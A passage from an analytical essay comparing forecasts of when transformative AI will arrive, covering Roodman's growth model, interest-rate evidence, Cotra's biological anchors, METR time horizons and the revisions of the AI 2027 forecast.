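The model fits history well overall but fits the last two centuries less well. Roodman tested it by fitting it to the data before a given date and forecasting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated values, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. This gap will probably widen, because the fitted curve rises from an actual $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That requires average growth of about 11% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

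Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could either surge or collapse. He does not believe that output will actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then crashed. He expects some kind of economic explosion if long-term patterns continue, with AI as the most plausible cause. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047 and presents the model as a challenge to the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

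The demographic transition can explain why that challenge has not proved right so far. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. If new ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires ever more researchers. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people, but this link broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the feedback loop, because companies could turn extra output into extra AI workers.

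This is a serious argument that AI could cause explosive growth, but it gives no information about when such AI will exist. The 2047 date comes from a curve fitted mostly to data from centuries in which people supplied the labour and the ideas. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, fitted a related curve to population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years. The similar date is weak confirmation, since both studies extrapolated from much the same historical data.

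### What interest rates should show

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices might reflect when they expect AI to transform the economy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the best indicator is the long-term *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth could raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

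The simplest version of the argument uses an equation called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, including the yearly risk of extinction, and *σ* measures how willing people are to consume less in some years and more in others. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. With *σ* at 2, near the top of the usual range, 30% growth would still imply an interest rate of 16%.

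Real rates have been far below these levels. In their original post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

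Low interest rates are much better evidence against confident forecasts of transformative AI than against moderate ones. Suppose that the 30-year real rate would be 2% without AI, and that investors see a 10% chance of AI raising growth to 30% a year after 20 years. If that happened, people would be so rich by the end of the 30 years that a bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them. But the bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases, so its price falls by only about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yearly rate from 2% to about 2.3%. A 50% chance would raise it to about 4.1%. Many other things can move interest rates by 0.3 percentage points, so investors could see a 10% chance of such growth without anyone being able to tell from rates.

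Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates on past data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries also showed that expected growth and real interest rates tended to rise together. These results support this link for ordinary changes in growth, but the data include no case where people expected growth close to 30% a year.

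The rule also has exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection, in which growth brings valuable new goods, so extra money may remain just as useful to people who are already rich. For example, someone who expects to buy a cure for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save. However, new goods would not cancel the effect of an extinction risk on rates.

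### How bonds react to new AI models

Researchers have also looked at whether interest rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, according to their summary. A July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

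Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeatedly drew random dates from the same years and measured the changes around them. The fall was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds (*p* = 0.039), but not over 30 days on either side (*p* = 0.132).

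They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved closer or further away. Rates fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, but didn't change significantly around the other 13. This result held up better, with corrected *p*-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows, and no single release was responsible for it.

Good news about AI therefore seems to have lowered interest rates, although under the simple argument it should raise them. If the standard model is right, investors reacted to each release by expecting less economic growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance, or both. The changes would have to be large, with expected growth falling by about 1.5 percentage points a year over 30 releases, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome falling by about 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi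 look for other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose savings determine bond prices expect to lose income. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain. Faster growth might also make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download, so the overall effect of AI news may be small.

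Economic theory does not settle whether expectations of transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which people's share of AI labour depends on how much wealth they have when it arrives. Competition to accumulate wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In a later model by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. If rates could move either way, their level is weak evidence of when investors expect transformative AI.

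### Whether investors know anything about AI

Even a clear signal would show only what investors believe. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, another copy of Chow and colleagues' original post, readers argued about whether investors had considered transformative AI at all. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information.) The usual reply is that anyone who expected transformative AI soon could borrow at today's low long-term rates, or bet that those rates will rise, and profit when other investors caught on.

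This reply is weaker for AI than for most subjects. The bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which might take many years, and the trader could run out of money first. If AI causes extinction before then, the bet never pays off. If AI makes everyone rich, the trader profits when they need the money least. A few well-informed investors might therefore bet too little to correct the price.

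Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that some bond investors pay attention to AI, but they may still forecast its progress poorly. Superforecasters and AI researchers studied specific questions about AI and still underestimated its progress. A market price, like any average, keeps the errors that most participants share. If most bond investors have the same doubts that superforecasters had in 2022, long-term rates will reflect those doubts until the investors change their minds.

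## The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a forecast based on how people build AI systems, which growth curves and interest rates leave out. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a *transformative model*, a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. It then estimates when a developer could afford that much computation.

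Cotra focused on computation because AI had improved largely as developers used more of it and it is easier to measure than data or ideas. She measured it in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

### How much computation training would take

Nobody had built a transformative model, so Cotra looked to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The answer depends on what one counts, so she used six counts, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the medians, which assume 2020 algorithms.

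| Anchor | Assumption | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like size, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
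| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly. Cotra first estimated about 10²⁷ operations for a lifetime. She raised that figure, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, would already produce transformative AI. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

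The other anchors assume that the model does about as many operations as a brain for each second of experience. A second here means the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text. The total is then

operations to train = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points depends on how many parameters, or adjustable values, the model has. Cotra called the seconds per data point the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for a skill like running a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

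In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman objected mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors, a weighted mixture that keeps the full spread of every anchor. The standard Bayesian method for combining separate measurements of one quantity produces a narrower estimate, closest to the most precise measurement. But the anchors are closer to rival theories, most of which must be wrong, and a mixture is a reasonable way to express that kind of doubt.

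### When a developer could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

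If algorithms take 2.5 years to halve the requirement, the effective compute that a developer can afford grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5

A requirement ten times higher would therefore delay the date by log 10 / log 2.46, or about 2.6 years. Moving from the medium to the long horizon, a factor of about 300, would add between six and seven years. Crossing the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take 33 years, or longer once the limits on spending and hardware prices apply. Each factor of ten takes 4.2 years after spending reaches its ceiling, and 8.3 years after hardware also stops getting cheaper.

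The full model gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chances in the first few years, when regulation or a lack of data could still hold developers back, and understated them late in the century, by which time researchers would probably have found another way to develop transformative AI. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), also warned that the numbers were still subject to change.

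A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. If the anchors are ranked from lowest to highest, their combined weight passes 50% at the medium horizon, which requires about 300 billion times as much computation as GPT-3. With growth of 2.46 times a year, that takes 29 years, until 2049. The calculation leaves out the fast rise in spending before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the later ceilings, which would delay it.

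### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Her main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because AI would then speed up its own development. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist and AI made them ten times faster, they would get there in one year. Programming also seemed learnable from short-horizon training, so the change reduced both the model size and the training horizon required.

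Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. This correction alone accounts for about two and a half of the ten years, by the calculation above.

One technical result, however, pushed Cotra's forecast later even though it made AI cheaper to train. In 2022 a paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by using smaller models and more data. But Cotra's method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the finding meant only that a model of that size needed more data. One reader objected that cheaper training should hardly be a reason to expect AI later. The objection is sound, and it exposes a weakness in tying the model's size to the brain's.

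Cotra's new probabilities were rough. She put the chance at 10% by about 2026 and 15% by 2030, and readers pointed out that this implied the yearly chance would drop in the late 2020s before rising steeply. She also acknowledged social pressure against a big revision, which would make her earlier report look less reasonable, and social pressure toward one, because most of the people around her expected AI soon.

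### The superforecasters' inputs

Some questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) matched inputs to Cotra's model. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into the model, the chance of affordable transformative AI fell to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, and the median date moved to about 2080 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

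The institute left the computation requirement unchanged, so the whole 30-year delay came from assuming that computation would become affordable more slowly. Actual growth was faster than Cotra had assumed, so the superforecasters' inputs made the forecast worse.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly after the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave a 3.8% chance. The direct question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year, which is a much stricter condition than the model's, that someone can afford the training run. Their direct answers were also inconsistent, since they gave a lower chance, 3%, of such growth by the later date of 2100.

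### Whether brain comparisons are informative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought nobody should use biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises his argument that AI advances through unpredictable changes of approach, any of which could make AI much easier to build. The amount of computation that evolution or a brain used would then be irrelevant to when AI arrives. He also concluded that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's model implied.

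*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops this objection by comparing the model to a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Someone who estimates the number of American car dealerships by multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. The method works only if the person roughly understands each quantity. A guess with no connection to the answer can be wrong by any amount, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. The post's main example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which is computation by nematodes.

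In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting bounds. On the model's projections, developers go within a century from being unable to run a brain-sized model to having enough computation to meet even quite conservative estimates of what AI needs. Anyone who expects AGI to take several centuries should therefore be able to say why that much computation would not be enough.

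This is a good answer to people who expect AI very late, but not to Yudkowsky. Training one huge model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, which is why Epoch AI describes the resulting date as a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky expected a better method to bring the date forward, and an upper bound cannot rule that out. The bound is also quite soft, since the model's estimate included a 22% chance that the computation would still be unaffordable in 2100.

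The blogger Nostalgebraist made the related criticism that the model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, even an absurdly high requirement eventually becomes affordable. Cotra did limit how far prices could fall, but Nostalgebraist was right to suggest that a model with many parts may depend heavily on one or two growth rates.

### The assumptions against measured trends

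Two retrospectives compare these growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) checks Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies Crox's findings to Cotra's original model.

| Input | Cotra's assumption, per year | Measured, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | × 1.3 | × 3 |
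| Computation per dollar | × 1.3 | × 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Spending on the largest training run | × 1.4 after 2025 | × 2.5 up to early 2025 |
| Effective compute | × 2.5 | × 10.7 to 12 |

(Astral Codex Ten gives the expected growth in effective compute as 3.6 times a year. That appears to be the measured growth in computing power alone, since Cotra's stated rates multiply to about 2.5.)

Every rate Cotra forecast was too low, though the one for hardware was only slightly low. Her spending forecast is harder to judge, because the measured rate covers years in which she also expected spending to rise rapidly. Astral Codex Ten considers that forecast close and says she more or less foresaw the data centre boom. Her model also left out the length of training runs, and longer runs added to the growth in computation.

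The clearest error was in algorithms, the part Cotra said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but would have to make progress towards a transformative model indirectly. Later research showed that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. If she had kept the 16 months, the simple calculation would have given 2043 instead of 2049. With the measured growth of 10.7 times a year, it gives 2031.

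In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's code with different inputs for *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, and eventually settled on a median AGI date of 2030 or earlier. He also criticised Cotra for treating rates such as algorithmic progress as single fixed numbers. The model's range of dates therefore reflected uncertainty about the requirement but not about these rates, which helps explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that now look central.

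### Anchors or growth rates

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and a model that keeps only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. In his view, a mistake about algorithms spoiled an otherwise remarkably good forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

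Crox's results suggest that both the growth rates and the compute requirement matter. Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy at about 2040. Using measured growth rates alone moved this date to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², moved it to 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030. Alexander credits that date to the corrected growth rates, but they account for only about half of the change. The lower requirement is uncertain because it depends on Crox's guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

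A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about Cotra's own revision. The revision included about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, a reasonable person could have chosen different values for many of the inputs and reached a much earlier date.

The requirement matters less when growth is fast. At 10.7 times a year, growing by a factor of ten takes about one year instead of 2.6, and going from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor takes 13 years instead of 33. This assumes that growth continues at that rate, which Crox doubts. By about 2030, data centres for the next generation of models would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

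Developers have tested only the lowest anchor. Crox estimates that OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations with 2022 algorithms. At the measured rate of progress, that equals about 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is the median of the lifetime anchor, but o1 was not transformative. Alexander also thinks the short horizon has been ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But Cotra's horizon describes the data used in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. By these estimates, developers were also still far from 10³² operations.

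People also disagree about whether the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected has happened. Alexander thinks it had not by February 2026, because AI had kept improving mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms. The reply points to reasoning models, which gain ability by working longer on each answer. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, two to three times as many as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as many as the one before. Cotra's model has no term for computation used after training. One commenter defended her by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

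Some forecasters have kept Cotra's framework but replaced her numbers. One reviewer of the draft compared the framework to a climate model and thought everyone should use it with their own estimate of the compute requirement. Sarma and colleagues argue that such models should face adversarial testing, as climate models do. The AI Futures Project's original model also used a requirement in effective compute, but for AI that could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model set this requirement using METR's time horizons.

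## AI 2027 and its revised dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The forecast behind it started from METR's time horizons rather than from comparisons with the human brain.

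### How METR measures time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task was to say which of four files was a shell script, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times.

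AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues described this for each system with the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was typically between a sixth and a quarter as long. For example, if *β* is 0.86, a system with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has an 80% horizon of 20 minutes.

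The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, even if it averages about 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

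The people METR timed were also new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on some tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an employee who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Growth was faster towards the end. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

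The result depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and measured 14 systems again. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The systems had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for older ones such as GPT-4 and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper.

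Long horizons are especially hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that the range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

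Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of tasks for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes in length, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth over the easier range may be a poor guide to later doublings.

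However, growth had not slowed by late 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

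### From a trend to a date

Suppose AI could replace a company's programmers once it had an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. In May 2026 the longest measured 80% horizon was about three hours, so it would have to grow by a factor of 667, or about 9.4 doublings. That would take just over three years, until mid-2029, if each doubling took four months, or five and a half years, until late 2031, if each took seven.

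The doublings may also get shorter. If the first takes *T* months and each takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

months. The table shows how many years it would take to get from three hours to various horizons.

| Horizon required | 4 months, constant | 7 months, constant | 4 months, shortening | 7 months, shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
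| One year (2,000 hours) | 3.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 4.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Raising the required horizon tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which always take 13 months at the faster rate if the doubling time is constant. If each doubling is shorter than the last, each further tenfold increase adds less time, and the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling.

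Forecasters disagree about all three inputs. On the doubling time, *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would probably slow again that year or the next. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and companies could not keep raising its share of their computing budgets. The 3.6-month figure from November does not yet show this slowdown.

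The required horizon is harder to determine because METR's tasks are less messy than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate that AI had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks implied horizons more than 30 times as long. METR's use of newcomers explains part of this gap, but Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

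The same company's figures look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the share of tasks that AI completed by itself rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. AI was therefore more likely to complete the longer tasks in October than the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Someone who needs reliable AI could get quite different dates from the same company's data than someone who is happy to discard three attempts out of four.

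### The AI 2027 timelines model

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that could do any programming task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method was a version of the calculation above. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in about four and a half months. The forecaster Eli Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. They gave 45% weight to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 10% to each taking longer, and the rest to a constant doubling time. In all three cases, they also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

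In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. The main objection was to the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Titotal pointed out that, in the model, even AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Nearly half the forecast therefore relied on a curve whose end date depended only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, and the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain.

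AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is. If today's horizon were a nanosecond, today's doublings would be slower, and the whole curve would shift later. This addresses the nanosecond example, but it requires the forecaster to judge how far along the curve AI already is.

The group's main argument that doublings will shorten is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition. The horizon can never become infinite if every doubling takes the same time, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the doublings start to shorten or by how much. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of programming. Comparing tasks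 of hours with tasks of weeks suggested that each doubling was 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. If the first doubling took four months and the time per doubling fell by the same percentage as the difficulty, the horizon would become infinite after 57 months at 7% or 13 months at 30%.

Titotal also complained that the forecasters had barely tested the model against the past. When the model was run backwards, its median curves fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. They also implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The group traced most of the mismatch to a bug. After the bug was fixed, the version with shrinking doubling times fitted the past much better, but the version with constant doubling times fitted it worse. The group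 admits that the better fit was lucky, since nobody had run this check before publication.

Even a good fit would have been weak evidence for the forecast. Titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data and could hardly tell them apart over the years already measured. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this criticism. It is more damaging than the bug, which could be fixed, because in 2025 there were too few measurements to choose between the curves.

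The write-up of the model's second method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best people at those tasks. But the simulations used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, which differed from the curve's prediction. The group said the curve had informed the forecasters' choices, but accepted that it had connected the parts of the method poorly.

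Finally, *AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but no version of the model had produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the figure in the model was 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI systems. Members of the group had plotted new results on it as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland later agreed that the graph did not represent the model. By then the graph was also hurting the forecast's reputation. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, whereas the graph showed four hours by the end of the year.

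The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The bug alone had made the median date nine months too early. Together, the corrections, including a few of the group's own, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group calls this normal for a young field. Still, the corrections moved the date by 27 months without any news about AI, and the original date was only 28 months away when the forecast was made.

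### How the 2025 predictions came out

*AI 2027* contained many predictions that people could check within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project.) Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and by August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%.

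AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI would be earning revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. This was a good forecast, since respondents to the AI Digest survey had underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by almost half. Coding scores fell well short of the scenario, in which the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

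How well AI 2027 predicted time horizons depends on what counts as its prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which AI progressed as fast as in the story. Readers saw the graph, so a grade based on what they saw would use the 0.66 figure.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the overall figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median would have been 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded themselves, and judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

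These grades are weak evidence about the most controversial part of the story, in which AI systems that do AI research dramatically accelerate progress during 2027, because the story's predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends. The closest thing to a test was its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at AI companies. That speedup was behind the predicted pace, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

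### The revisions

By December 2025 the group had replaced the old model with a new one, whose main milestone was the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色) reported that the new model's central dates were May 2031 for this milestone and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. Isshiki attributed the delay to physical limits on electricity, data centres and chips, but these can't be the whole explanation, because corrections to the old model had already pushed its forecasts back by more than two years.

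The forecasters adjust the model's results by their own judgement. The table gives their resulting median dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

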